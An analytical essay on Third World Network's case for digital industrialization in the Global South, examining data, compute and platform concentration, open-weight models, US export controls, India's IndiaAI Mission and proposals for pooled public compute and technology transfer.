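# Third World Network on Digital Industrialization and Big Tech Concentration in the Global South

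## Third World Network and the idea of digital industrialization

Third World Network (TWN) is a non-profit research and advocacy organisation based in Penang, Malaysia. It grew out of a conference that the Consumers' Association of Penang held in November 1984, and it promotes the interests of developing countries in trade, finance, health and the environment. TWN and the writers it publishes argue that these countries must build their own digital industries, with active help from the state, or else depend on a few American and Chinese firms. They call this programme digital industrialization.

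Third World Network (TWN) is small for its reach. It lists 47 full-time and part-time staff and has offices in Kuala Lumpur, Geneva, Delhi and Beijing, while sister secretariats in Montevideo and Accra cover Latin America and Africa. Its Geneva staff follow the UN agencies and the World Trade Organization. TWN's list of priorities has no separate heading for digital policy, which it addresses through trade agreements, intellectual property and technology transfer. This helps explain why its writing about AI so often turns to trade law.

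### Reading TWN's publications

TWN publishes SUNS, a daily trade bulletin from Geneva, along with books and briefing papers. Its magazine, Third World Resurgence, is now quarterly and online, and its second issue of 2024 was devoted to AI. The TWN Info Service circulates articles by subject, many of them from SUNS. All of these carry TWN's name, so an article's byline and the small print at its foot are better guides than the letterhead to whose opinion it contains.

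Most entries in Third World Network's *TWN Info Service on WTO Issues* (2026) are news reports by one journalist, D. Ravi Kanth. The reports can be partisan (in a headline of 10 March 2026, a US proposal "threatens South economies"), but they mainly relay what governments said. Other entries are by outside writers, and only some of these are labelled "Opinion". *The Moratorium Trap* (Goh, 2026) is closer to an institutional voice. It is a numbered "TWN MC14 Update" that draws on TWN's own delegation to a ministerial conference, though it too is based on a Ravi Kanth news report, according to its closing note.

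It is harder to tell whether Lean's *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (2026) reflects TWN's own position. The article reports a joint statement by two coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, so its demands, such as a global facility for public computing power, are theirs. But IGF's *A Global Compact for Digital Justice* (2023) lists TWN as a member of the Forum, and TWN helped to organise a strategy meeting with the Forum in Penang in March 2024, according to IT for Change's *Global Digital Justice Forum* page. Lean mentions neither link. TWN probably sympathises with the statement, but these links don't show that it has adopted each demand in its own name.

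### Producing, using and controlling

Digital industrialization means building a country's own capacity to produce digital goods, services and AI, rather than only using those of foreign firms. Suppose every citizen, clinic and factory in a country uses foreign AI services and no local firm makes any. The country has full internet access and very high AI adoption, but no digital industrialization. If its suppliers double their prices or leave, no local firm can replace them. If no other foreign supplier can do so at a bearable cost either, the country is digitally dependent, though it may still be well off. Whether a country has the capacity to produce is a separate question from whether that capacity is worth its cost.

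Building a digital industry requires internet access. Nandini Chami of IT for Change, an Indian non-profit that appears often in this debate, told a UN consultation that connectivity is a "necessary but insufficient condition for digital equality" (Chami, 2025).

Digital sovereignty is also different from digital industrialization because it concerns control. Rwanda's data policy, for example, lets foreign firms store data in clouds abroad but keeps that data under Rwandan law, so the state gains some control without any local firm producing a cloud service. Rashmi Banga, an economist at the UN's trade and development body UNCTAD, gave this example at a Geneva event covered in *South needs data digitalization policies, say CSO experts* (James, 2019).

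Banga defined digital industrialization more loosely, as a rise in digital content at all levels of industrialization. A factory that rents foreign software and installs foreign robots would meet this definition. Her policy proposals, which included national data ownership, technology transfer and support for start-ups, put more emphasis on production, but people who use the term do not always mean the same thing by it.

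In *Digital Industrialisation in Developing Countries*, Singh (2017) would leave ordinary software and internet applications largely to global companies, because most countries would struggle to match them. Parminder Jeet Singh, then executive director of IT for Change, saw the opening in services that run on local data, such as transport, farming or health platforms. The South Centre, a Geneva think-tank of developing-country governments, published an extract the next year as *Digital economy policies for developing countries* (Singh, 2018). A note in the extract concedes that many national attempts at operating systems and search engines had not gone well. This division is harder to apply to today's general-purpose AI models. A firm trains such a model once and sells it across many sectors and countries, so it looks more like the software Singh would have left to global companies than the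 local data services he wanted built at home.

### From a magazine article to a ministerial decision

TWN's readers met an early version of the idea in 2017, when Third World Resurgence ran *Digitalisation and the gig economy*, an essay by Singh and Richard Hill, a former official of the International Telecommunication Union. The essay treats data as a raw material that platforms collect free of charge in developing countries and process, mostly in the United States, into what Singh and Hill call digital intelligence. In their view, Uber's main asset is its knowledge of traffic, commuters and drivers. They admit that the parallel with older commodity trade is only partial, since the platforms seldom sell the finished intelligence and instead rent out services built on it. They warn of "digital dependency" and want developing countries to stay out of digital trade talks until they have built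 "digital sovereignty", but deny wanting "digital de-globalisation". The essay does not use the term "digital industrialization".

They do occur in Singh's paper of the same year for the Commonwealth Secretariat, which gives the programme five parts: laws that make electronic transactions easy and secure, support for start-ups and other domestic firms, public data infrastructure, regulation of platform monopolies and, where needed, platforms run by the public or by communities. Little of this requires keeping foreign firms out. A year later Singh, Deborah James of the Center for Economic and Policy Research in Washington and a global union federation organised a workshop at the UN's Internet Governance Forum, *How Can Developing Countries Do Digital Industrialization?* (2018).

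The Geneva event followed on 4 April 2019. A Nigerian traders' association and an East African trade union confederation organised it, and Singh chaired it. James, a campaigner on the same side as the speakers, wrote the account that TWN circulated. One speaker, Martin Luther Munu of Uganda's Economic Policy Research Centre, noted that Uganda counts a firm as medium-sized if it has up to $97,000 in assets, while Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon each had between $340 billion and $1 trillion. Munu wanted governments first to secure their freedom to make policy, then to use it to improve infrastructure, skills and regulation at home. That July, another TWN report, *Digital transformation aid must not be conditioned on new e-com rules* (Mohamadieh, 2019), described the same order of priorities from a session that South Africa had organised at the World Trade Organization.

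At the World Trade Organization (WTO), governments negotiate common rules for trade in goods and services and for intellectual property. It has 166 members, according to eTrade for all, a UN-led information service. Ministers meet about every two years, and a General Council of all members acts between meetings. Both decide by consensus, meaning a proposal passes if no member present formally objects. One government can therefore block a new rule or the renewal of a temporary one. Groups of members may make agreements among themselves, but adding these to the WTO's rulebook requires everyone's consent. The consensus rule gives small economies a rare source of bargaining power, and TWN's news service reported in July 2026 that developing countries had declared it "non-negotiable" in talks on reform.

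WTO members included digital industrialization in a decision at the 2024 Abu Dhabi ministerial conference. The final draft, the WTO's *Work Programme on Electronic Commerce* (2024), commits them to further discussion and study of the effects of the moratorium on customs duties for electronic transmissions, and of how to level the playing field for poorer members "to advance their digital industrialization". The same sentence appears in the adopted text, as reproduced by Vahini Naidu of the South Centre. Naidu calls the acknowledgement "a significant milestone" and credits the African Group, which had pushed for the term at the WTO since 2017.

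It has little legal force, because members promised only to discuss digital industrialization and did not define the term or grant an exemption from any rule. Naidu concedes that "level the playing field" is also ambiguous. It could mean equal tariffs and equally open digital policies, or giving latecomers the tools that rich countries used. WTO's *Members discuss role of digital industrialization, technology transfer in enhancing e-commerce* (2025) shows that when members took up the subject the next year, they talked mostly about connectivity, infrastructure, skills, regulation and training. A country could do well on all five and still have no AI firms. The 2024 decision also set the work programme to expire in March 2026, and the ministers who met that month left its future to later talks, as Digital Watch's *WTO Ministerial* reported.

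### The argument in four premises

Put together from these authors, the case for digital industrialization runs as follows.

1. A few firms, most of them in the United States and China, control the data, platforms and compute (chips, data centres and cloud services) that digital production needs.
2. Countries that lack these inputs become dependent on the firms that have them.
3. Governments can build domestic capacity by deliberate policy.
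4. Trade rules take away some of the tools that such a policy needs.

Third World Network concludes that developing countries should adopt industrial policies for the digital economy and refuse, or at least postpone, trade commitments that would limit their policy options.

Concentration is the least disputed of these claims, but it does not by itself establish dependence. A buyer facing two sellers is safe enough if it can switch easily between them, so a claim of dependence must also show that switching is hard or that all the sellers might change their terms together. The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) asserts the link for AI, saying that most developing countries lack the capability to build it and "risk entrenching dependence on external AI solutions", some of them trained on those countries' own data. The economist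 Wim Naudé (2021) argues more specifically that home-grown platforms in late-industrialising countries need a more supportive environment if they are to avoid lock-in, on bad terms, to Western or Chinese hardware, standards and systems of cyber governance.

China is the usual example of what policy can achieve. Singh attributes its digital sector "considerably" to protectionism and notes that Alibaba's platform relied on government purchases in its early stages. But at the 2019 event, Banga said that UNCTAD was still working on a project to find out which policies had made China a leader. China also has a home market that few other countries can match.

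The third and fourth premises depend on each other. A country loses little from a trade rule that forbids a policy unless that policy can build competitive firms, in which case the country may lose a great deal.

### Infant industries and policy space

The main economic argument for digital industrialization is infant-industry protection, which means sheltering new domestic firms until they can compete with established foreign ones. A new firm's costs start high because its staff are still learning and its output is small, while an established firm has already passed this stage. Under open competition, the new firm may fail before its costs fall, even if it would eventually have been the cheaper producer. A tariff, a subsidy or a guaranteed government contract gives it time to bring its costs down.

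Economists have long judged such protection by the Mill–Bastable test, which requires that the industry eventually survive without help and that its later benefits exceed the cost of the help. An industry can meet the first condition and still fail the second. Suppose a foreign service costs $10 a year and a local newcomer must charge $14. After five years behind a tariff, the newcomer can charge $9. Buyers overpay by $4 a year for five years and then save $1 a year, so they need twenty years of savings to break even. If they value each year's dollar 5% less than the previous year's, they never break even, although the local firm has become the cheaper supplier. If the foreign firm cuts its price in the meantime, buyers fare even worse by comparison. Defenders of protection can reply that this calculation omits the skills that spread to other local firms and the value of having an alternative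 when a foreign supplier withdraws. The value of that alternative depends on how much buyers actually rely on the foreign supplier.

Digital markets strengthen the arguments both for and against protecting new firms. Abhijit Das, then head of India's Centre for WTO Studies, told the Geneva audience that an incumbent with a huge amount of data gains more from each new batch than a small firm would. If Das is right, newcomers will rarely catch up without help. Even with tariff protection they may not catch up, because the incumbent keeps collecting data in the rest of the world.

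Policy space is the freedom a government keeps, under its trade and investment commitments, to choose its own economic measures, whether or not it uses that freedom. Banga objected that proposed digital trade rules would rule out measures before poorer countries had tried them, such as requirements to store data locally or disclose source code. Such agreements usually contain exceptions for "legitimate" public policy, but Banga thought these too subjective to rely on. A government's budget also limits its choices. Jose (2026), in *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy*, a study for the International Institute for Sustainable Development, explains that rich countries can afford subsidies and large government contracts, while many poorer ones cannot and so find protective measures more realistic.

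The argument rests on a historical claim. Singh described digital industrialization as "the same industrialization policies that developed countries took when they industrialized". This claim has considerable support. The United States taxed imported manufactures heavily for most of the nineteenth century, and Japan and South Korea protected their carmakers in the twentieth. But Argentina and India also kept high tariffs for decades after 1945, and many of the factories they protected never became able to export. The record shows that protection can accompany industrial success, but not that it causes it.

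Critics of protection usually cite those factories. A firm with a captive market has less reason to improve and a strong reason to lobby for more protection. This hurts its customers, which for a digital firm include businesses in every other sector. Jose reports modelling in which the harm from duties on electronic transmissions would probably outweigh the revenue. Jose also reports a US argument that only economies with large domestic or regional markets could sustain protected firms.

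The usual reply is that governments can make support temporary and tie it to results, for example by setting an end date and withdrawing support from firms that miss targets for quality, price or exports. This answers the objection in principle, but it requires officials who can measure performance in a fast-moving field and ministers willing to let a national champion fail. None of the proposals that James relayed from Geneva, which range from local-content rules to mandatory technology sharing, includes an end date or a performance test for the domestic firms it would help.

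## How control of data, compute and platforms creates dependence

The case for protecting local digital firms depends on foreign leaders having an advantage that newcomers cannot soon overcome. Network effects, data feedback, high fixed costs and bundling could each create such an advantage, and all four help explain the strength of the big platforms. For AI models, the evidence is much stronger for fixed costs and bundling than for network effects or data feedback.

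### Where the advantage comes from

A service has network effects when each new user makes it more valuable to the others. Drivers join the ride-hailing app with the most passengers, and passengers open the app with the most drivers, so a cheaper rival with few of either struggles. Chatbots have weak network effects, since one person's use of ChatGPT does almost nothing for the next person. Switching between chatbots is also easy because, as Wang and Siler-Evans (2026) point out in *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, a study for the American think tank RAND, users have no files to convert and little to relearn. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the Chinese share of visits to chatbot sites rose from 3% to 13% in two months. By August it had fallen to about 6%, so newcomers can lose users almost as easily as they gain them.

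Data feedback works more slowly. A firm records what its users click, correct or abandon and uses those records to improve the service, which attracts more users. Maps, search engines and delivery apps rely heavily on this feedback, and Singh and Hill base their argument about Uber on it. Wang and Siler-Evans think a broad international user base may also help AI firms train their next models, but they do not measure the benefit. DeepSeek's rise suggests that such a user base is not decisive, because Chinese models had hardly any users outside China and Hong Kong before R1. The effect of data feedback may be stronger in industry. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that cheap open models are spreading AI through Chinese factories, logistics networks and robots, which produce data that rivals cannot collect from the web.

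The advantage of scale is clearer with compute. An AI developer must pay to train a model before it has any customers, and the cost doesn't depend on how many people later use the model. If training costs $1 billion, a firm with 500 million users must recover $2 from each, while a firm with 5 million must recover $200. Few companies can afford the initial expense. Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and OpenAI pledged to spend more than $300 billion in 2025, much of it on AI infrastructure, according to a New York Times article by Adam Satariano and Paul Mozur, reprinted in the NZ Herald.

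Amazon, Microsoft and Google also rent out computing power, so they can sell AI models to customers who already buy storage, login systems and databases from them. Customers who build on the whole package find it harder to leave than those who only chat with the model. Independent labs depend on the same companies. Anthropic and OpenAI, the makers of Claude and ChatGPT, get almost all their compute from cloud providers, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), a dataset from the American research group Epoch AI. Several of these companies now market "sovereign AI" packages to governments. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that the packages increase domestic control over computing and data, but often change the form of a country's dependence.

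### What the market figures measure

Lean's article for TWN on the July 2026 civil society statement cites RAND's finding that American services received about 93% of visits to the main language-model sites in August 2025, and Chinese services about 6%. Wang and Siler-Evans used estimates from the web-analytics firm Similarweb of visits to seven American and thirteen Chinese services, covering 135 countries. They could not count use through phone apps, on people's own machines, or through APIs, which let other companies' software send requests to a model. These omissions probably understate the Chinese share, because many Chinese models are free to download and most leading American ones are not. Among programmers, there may be no gap. *LLM Market Share*, an industry analysis by Ermut, puts China at about 7% of web visits in November 2025 but 51% of developer use, though the developer figure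 leaves out those who bring their own access keys. Shares also vary considerably by country, with Chinese services receiving 35% of visits in Yemen in 2025.

UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025) found that 100 companies carried out 40% of the world's business-funded research and development in 2022. About half were American and 13% Chinese, and no developing country other than China had a company on the list. UNCTAD took its data from an EU scoreboard that covers research of every kind, including cars and medicines. The New York Times article restated the result as 40% of global investment in AI, which the data cannot support.

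CIPESA (2026), a digital-policy group for East and Southern Africa, published the full text of the statement, in which the two coalitions write that a handful of US and Chinese corporations control "over 90% of global AI data center capacity". They cite no source. The figure most likely comes from the New York Times article, which reports that American and Chinese companies have more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) repeated the figure with that qualification, but the coalitions left the qualification out.

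The article draws on *AI Compute Sovereignty*, a study by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu at Oxford. They used the customer websites of nine large cloud providers, which together had about 70% of the cloud market, to find where each one offered AI chips. American firms had 87 of these hubs, Chinese firms 39 and European firms 6, so American and Chinese firms had 95% of the total. Their share of capacity could be different, because the study counted every hub equally, whatever its size. All nine providers were American, Chinese or European, so the results could not include an Indian or Brazilian provider.

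Epoch AI's estimate of who owns the world's AI chips, weighted by computing power, is a better test. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70%, and Google alone has about a quarter. All Chinese companies together had just over 5% at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips or computing power they rent abroad, although they run 30% of the hubs in the Oxford count. The coalitions' total may not be far off once one adds the smaller American owners, but the phrase "US and Chinese" wrongly suggests that the two countries' shares are similar.

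### A Chinese model on an American cloud

These market shares amount to dependence only if a country cannot easily switch suppliers. A country can be dependent even in a market with many sellers if only one of them serves its territory. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that a state may control some layers of AI, such as its data, and rely on foreign suppliers for others. Dependence therefore has to be assessed for each layer by asking what the country would lose without its current supplier and what it could use instead.

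A health ministry in a country with no AI data centre might sort patients' letters with a Chinese open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. It might run the model on chips rented from an American cloud company. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists price hikes, sabotage and political interference among the risks of such an arrangement.

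If the price rises, the increase comes from the cloud company, because the ministry already has its own copy of the model and can take it to another provider. Moving is cheap if the ministry rents only chips, but expensive if it has built the system around the provider's own databases and login tools. A worldwide chip shortage would be worse because every provider would charge more, and the ministry would have to pay more or use a smaller model.

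If the provider leaves, the ministry loses its servers. Unless it kept backups, it also loses its patient data and any version of the model it adapted. With backups, it can rent from another data centre abroad. Most countries have little choice but to rent abroad, as more than 150 had no AI hub in the Oxford data. The Kenyan start-up Qhala does so, and its staff fit their work into the morning, when most American programmers are asleep and the connection is faster. A ministry could work this way on letters, but probably not on anything urgent.

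A government might also cut off access. The Chinese government could stop future releases, but the ministry would keep the copy on its disks, so the model would become outdated rather than disappear. The US government could order every American cloud company to drop the ministry at once. The ministry would probably still be using American technology if it moved to a Chinese cloud, the obvious alternative. Hawkins and colleagues distinguish three aspects of "compute sovereignty" that are often confused: where a data centre stands, who owns it and who makes its chips. Of the 19 hubs that Chinese firms ran outside China, all but three used chips from the American company Nvidia.

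The ministry therefore depends on foreign chips much more than on the foreign model. It would be more exposed with a closed model, because it would have no copy to move. Brookings (2026) recommends that governments map their dependencies in this way and then use a wider range of suppliers, as a practical alternative to full self-sufficiency.

### Free weights and falling prices

The ministry has a copy of the model, which is also the best reason to doubt that a few firms can keep the rest of the world dependent. If anyone can download a capable model, and the cost of running it falls every month, the leading firms' huge spending gives them little power over other people.

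Both trends are real. Roodman and Bye's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) summarises Epoch AI research showing that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 needed about 30 cents a question to score 75% on a PhD-level science test. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The Chinese lab Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro for free on 4 November 2026. A month later, the model led all open-weight models on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, as Sebastian Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

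Falling prices are weaker evidence against dependence than free weights are. The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) draws the opposite lesson from Epoch AI's numbers in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, arguing that open models threaten the leading firms less than they seem to because those firms' own models are also getting cheaper. OpenAI made both models in the example, which fits this view. The ministry benefits from lower prices whichever firms win, but a low price doesn't protect it from being cut off. However, *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of running benchmarks had stayed flat or risen, partly because the models had grown larger. A local firm trying to match the leaders may therefore miss the savings available to a ministry content with last year's quality.

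Free weights protect against losing a model, but not against losing the chips it runs on. TWN's allies have anticipated the objection. The Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), a submission to the UN, calls open software, data and models "necessary, but not sufficient". The July statement adds that even open models often depend on proprietary systems for hosting and distribution.

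### Two US export controls

In 2026 the US government twice used export controls in ways that tested this argument. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials feared that users could get around Fable's safeguards to get help with cyberattacks, a danger Anthropic considered overstated. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. This was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). The European Union, which had negotiated for weeks to get access to Mythos, lost it within days (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). The department lifted the order on 30 June,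 and Fable was back on public sale by the next day.

So the US government can cut off the whole world's access to a closed American model almost overnight. The damage was probably modest, since the order lasted less than three weeks and customers could still use older models and those of other companies. The order also had a downside for the United States. An industry source quoted in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) expected foreign customers to hesitate before committing to American AI. The order would not have affected the health ministry with its Chinese model, which is a point in favour of open weights.

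Open weights help much less with the chip rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips, anywhere in the world, for data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, sets out the details. The ministry is not a Chinese company, so this licence requirement would not stop it from running the model it has, but it might wait longer for the next one. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to foreign data centres entirely.

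The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but exempts qualifying buyers with an American headquarters or parent company. A Brazilian firm that wants to build its own AI cloud must therefore wait for a licence, while a qualifying American competitor in Brazil does not. The US government says it is worried that chips leak to China, and the worry has some basis. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips there through Malaysia. It is too early to tell how often officials will refuse licences. But the exemption favours American cloud companies in some of the countries best placed to build alternatives, and it would do so even if all AI models were free.

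This is better evidence of dependence than any of the market shares. It supports TWN's argument about compute, but TWN's argument about models remains fairly weak.

### Are Chinese firms held to the same standard?

The July statement blames "US and Chinese" corporations together. Lean's report for TWN omits the sentence containing that phrase, though it quotes the one before it. The report describes American policy as an effort to preserve dominance. "In contrast", it relays the Chinese government's "vision of global collaboration" on AI, with equal rights and opportunities for all countries, without comparing that vision with what Chinese firms do. The report is harder on the United States than on China, though one news report doesn't establish an editorial line.

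Lean could justify giving less attention to a country with 6% of visits than to one with 93% when discussing chatbots and compute, but not when discussing networks. El Kadi's doctoral thesis, *Woven Networks* (London School of Economics, 2025), cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei built about 70% of Africa's 4G networks. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026), Rhodium Group expects China's strength in networks and devices, together with its cheap open-weight models, to make it the default supplier for connected industries, especially in the Global South's aspiring manufacturing hubs.

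El Kadi asked whether Chinese investment of this kind helps host countries build their own capacity. The thesis examines Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese equipment maker, in Algeria and Egypt, and draws on 107 interviews and an original dataset. China's digital expansion helped widen internet access, and local staff gained management skills as more of them reached senior posts. But the expansion added little to the technical capabilities or productivity of the domestic industry. Like their Western competitors, the two companies made it harder for local firms to gain market share.

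The thesis covers two equipment makers in two countries, which is a narrow base for conclusions about AI. Local engineers can also take apart and adapt an open-weight model, which they cannot do with a sealed router. Still, the thesis gives no reason to expect Chinese firms to transfer more technology than Western ones. The host governments are partly responsible, since both appear to have put quick access to modern equipment ahead of long-term learning.

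## Industrial policy, public infrastructure and technology transfer

A government can have good reason to fear dependence on foreign chips and still be unable to build an alternative. Burcu Kilic's *AI, Innovation and the Public Good* (2025), a paper from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, tries to show how it could. Kilic studies technology policy at CIGI and at Harvard's Carr Center. Lean, who edits Third World Resurgence, presented the paper approvingly to the magazine's readers in *Steering AI towards the public interest*.

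### Kilic's programme

Kilic argues that most national AI strategies are plans to adopt AI on infrastructure that Amazon, Microsoft and Google own. She wants governments to buy from local firms where their trade commitments allow. When a ministry orders a translation tool from a local start-up, the start-up gains income and experience before it can compete abroad. This works only if a local firm can do the job. Otherwise the contract goes to a company that resells an American service under its own name.

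Big technology companies now do much of the basic research in AI, so they choose the subjects. Kilic would spend public research money on subjects they neglect, such as security, privacy and explaining how models reach their answers, and on applied work with local industry. She also supports a "national research cloud", a public pool of computing power for universities that cannot afford their own. She thinks it must be independent of the technology companies, or it will end up subsidising them. She advises countries to start with smaller models, which need fewer chips and less foreign capital.

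Kilic's last instrument is competition law. Regulators could block a dominant firm from buying a promising start-up, or force it to sell part of its business. She prefers such structural measures to rules about conduct, which are hard to monitor and easy to evade.

Kilic points out that start-ups in the European Union can train models on public supercomputers, but move to the big commercial clouds once they have customers to serve. Her proposed research cloud has the same weakness, because it would not provide the chips that a popular product needs day and night.

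Most of Lean's article faithfully summarizes Kilic, but at the end Lean goes further and endorses a broader search for digital sovereignty, citing other writers' calls for a "Digital Non-Aligned Movement" of countries outside the influence of the technology powers. Lean leaves out an important admission by Kilic, who compares industrial policy to education and health care, where the case for government action is strong but the evidence is not necessarily definitive.

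Kilic's evidence comes mainly from older industries. Japan's government sheltered its carmakers and asked General Motors and Ford to leave, and South Korea's planners moved from heavy industry to semiconductors. In Finland, a council under the prime minister coordinated research policy, though it lost prominence around the time of Nokia's decline. Kilic says that countries copying China have often lacked the capital, institutional links or political will, or have aimed too high, for example at large AI models. That describes most low-income countries fairly well. She also observes that many governments copied the EU's privacy law without the institutions to enforce it. A government without such institutions would also struggle to win a merger case against Google.

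The CIGI paper opens with DeepSeek's R1, which Kilic takes as proof that newcomers can still compete. They can, but a Chinese hedge fund financed DeepSeek, so its success is weak evidence that public programmes would work.

### India's public chips

India is a better test. In March 2024 its government approved the IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years, a little under half of it for compute. By the end of 2025 the government counted about 38,000 AI chips in the scheme, against an original target of 10,000. Private companies, most of them Indian, own the chips and rent them out. The state subsidizes the rent, and users pay less than a dollar an hour on average.

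Twelve teams won support to build foundation models, which are general-purpose models that serve as a base for other software. One team, the start-up Sarvam, received access to 4,096 Nvidia chips. In February 2026 it presented a model with 105 billion parameters, trained from scratch and designed for Indian languages.

So public money can quickly create domestic AI capacity. It is harder to say whether that capacity is worth the cost, because a subsidised model still has to attract users who could get a better foreign one for little money. The scheme has also reduced dependence on American clouds more than on American chips. Sarvam's allocation equals more than a tenth of the 38,000-chip pool, so the pool can support only a few projects of this size at once.

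### A country with a $10 billion economy

India's economy is worth about $4 trillion, so spending on the mission is a very small share of it. A country with a $10 billion economy, roughly the size of Malawi's, would have about $3 million over five years if it spent the same share. If an advanced chip costs $40,000, including its part of the server and network, that money would buy fewer than 80 chips. Sarvam used more than 50 times as many chips for its model.

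Owning chips also makes sense only if people use them enough. A $40,000 chip that runs constantly for four years costs $1.14 an hour. If the country's researchers keep it busy a fifth of the time, each useful hour costs $5.70. If a foreign cloud rents out the same chip for $2.50 an hour, the country would have to keep its own busy nearly half the time to break even, before paying for electricity and staff.

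Even a weak grid can supply the roughly 100 kilowatts needed to run and cool a small cluster of eighty chips. But the supply has to be steady, and running on diesel during power cuts is expensive. A cluster of 100,000 chips, the scale that leading companies build, would need more power than some of the poorest countries generate.

The small market is harder to overcome. A local firm must spread the cost of its model over far fewer customers than Sarvam can, and the government's own orders may be too few to keep one supplier in business. Competition law also gives such a country little leverage. Its government can stop a foreign giant from buying a local start-up, but if it ordered Google to sell a division, Google could leave the country and lose little by doing so.

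Kilic's advice to start small passes this test better than her other proposals. Adapting an existing open-weight model to a local language or to crop diseases can take a few chips running for a few days. The country would still depend on a foreign developer for the original model, but it could keep its copy. Kilic thinks even small economies can develop modest national models, and she calls it short-sighted to settle for hosting a foreign company's data centre. She argues that these centres bring few lasting jobs or skills and that their owners keep the "kill switch". She is probably right about the data centres, but her case for national models would be stronger if it included a budget for one.

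### Sharing the cost

Several small countries can share a supercomputer that none of them could fully use alone. LUMI, in Finland, has about 12,000 AI-capable chips and cost roughly €200 million to build and run. The EU paid half and eleven countries paid the rest. Each of the eleven, including Estonia and Iceland, gets computing time in proportion to its contribution.

Pooling therefore solves much of the problem of scale, as long as someone pays. Each member still needs engineers to use its share, and members depend on the host country. LUMI's members also had fast networks, strong universities and EU funding. A group of low-income neighbouring countries would have less of each.

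In a July 2026 statement, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance called for a global public facility to pool compute, or a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. The two coalitions addressed the statement to the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which opened in Geneva on 6 July. According to the text published by CIPESA, a central hub would coordinate research centres in many places and give access to researchers and innovators from developing countries.

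The other demands are broader:

- an end to "AI extractivism", meaning AI development that harms people and the environment for profit;
- a worldwide halt to the sale and use of AI that seriously threatens human rights, including spyware and autonomous weapons, and a binding UN treaty on transnational corporations;
- data rules that respect each country's "development sovereignty" and let communities decide how others reuse their data;
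- "common but differentiated responsibilities" for rich and poor countries.

Lean reported the statement for TWN, which belongs to the Forum, but there is no similar evidence that TWN belongs to the Global South Alliance. The demands are therefore those of the coalitions.

The coalitions' proposal for the compute facility gives no budget, number of chips, host country or rule for allocating computing time. CERN is a helpful model in one respect, since its members pay roughly in proportion to national income. But AI chips become outdated within a few years, so members would have to keep replacing them. In its May submission to the UN, the Global Digital Justice Forum called for international public finance because private investors avoid risky projects with low returns. It conceded that a crisis in development finance makes the money hard to raise. Its 2023 *Submission of Inputs for the Global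 Digital Compact* proposed a compulsory "Digital Development Tax" on dominant digital companies, which is a possible source of funding. The July statement does not mention the tax.

### Who should pay

The coalitions take the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" from climate law. Under it, all countries must act on a shared problem, but rich countries must do more because they contributed more to it and have more money and technology. The UN climate convention of 1992 applied the principle by listing the richest countries and requiring them to help pay for action in poorer ones. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emission limits only for developed countries.

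In the coalitions' version of the principle, the shared problem is the harm AI does to people and the environment. They argue that rules on trade, tax and intellectual property move wealth from South to North, and that the world should make up for this by financing locally led AI in the South. The Forum's May submission calls the principle a "ground norm" for AI governance.

Climate negotiators could measure each country's emissions, but there is no agreed measure of the harm a country's AI industry does, or of how much the country therefore owes. China is a more awkward problem because the 1992 climate convention treats it as a developing country. Copying the convention's lists would therefore exempt China, although the coalitions blame Chinese companies as well as American ones. The coalitions could avoid this by basing contributions on AI revenue or chip ownership, but the US and Chinese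 governments would then have to agree to pay the most.

The principle has led to funding, though slowly. In 2009 rich countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020, and they reached that amount in 2022, according to the OECD. The same delay would matter more in AI, where a chip can lose much of its value in two years.

### What technology transfer would mean for AI

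A country with money and chips still needs the knowledge to use them. Technology transfer means passing technical knowledge, rights and skills to firms or institutions that can then use and adapt them. In AI, people use the term for very different things.

| What the recipient gets | What it can then do | What it may still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Run the model and adapt it to local tasks | The means to rebuild it or check what it learned from |
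| Training code | Repeat or change the training process | Data and chips |
| Data | Train and test its own models | New data as the old set ages |
| Chips | Train and run models | The ability to make or replace them |
| Staff training | Judge, repair and improve systems | The pay to keep its experts |
| Rights to adapt | Change and sell a product legally | The skill to do so |

Open-weight models already provide the first of these for free, though sometimes without full rights. Kilic points out that Meta promoted its Llama 3 model as open while restricting how people could use it. Staff training probably matters most, since a country without skilled engineers cannot do much with the rest. The Chinese firms that El Kadi studied fell short on training, at least in technical skills.

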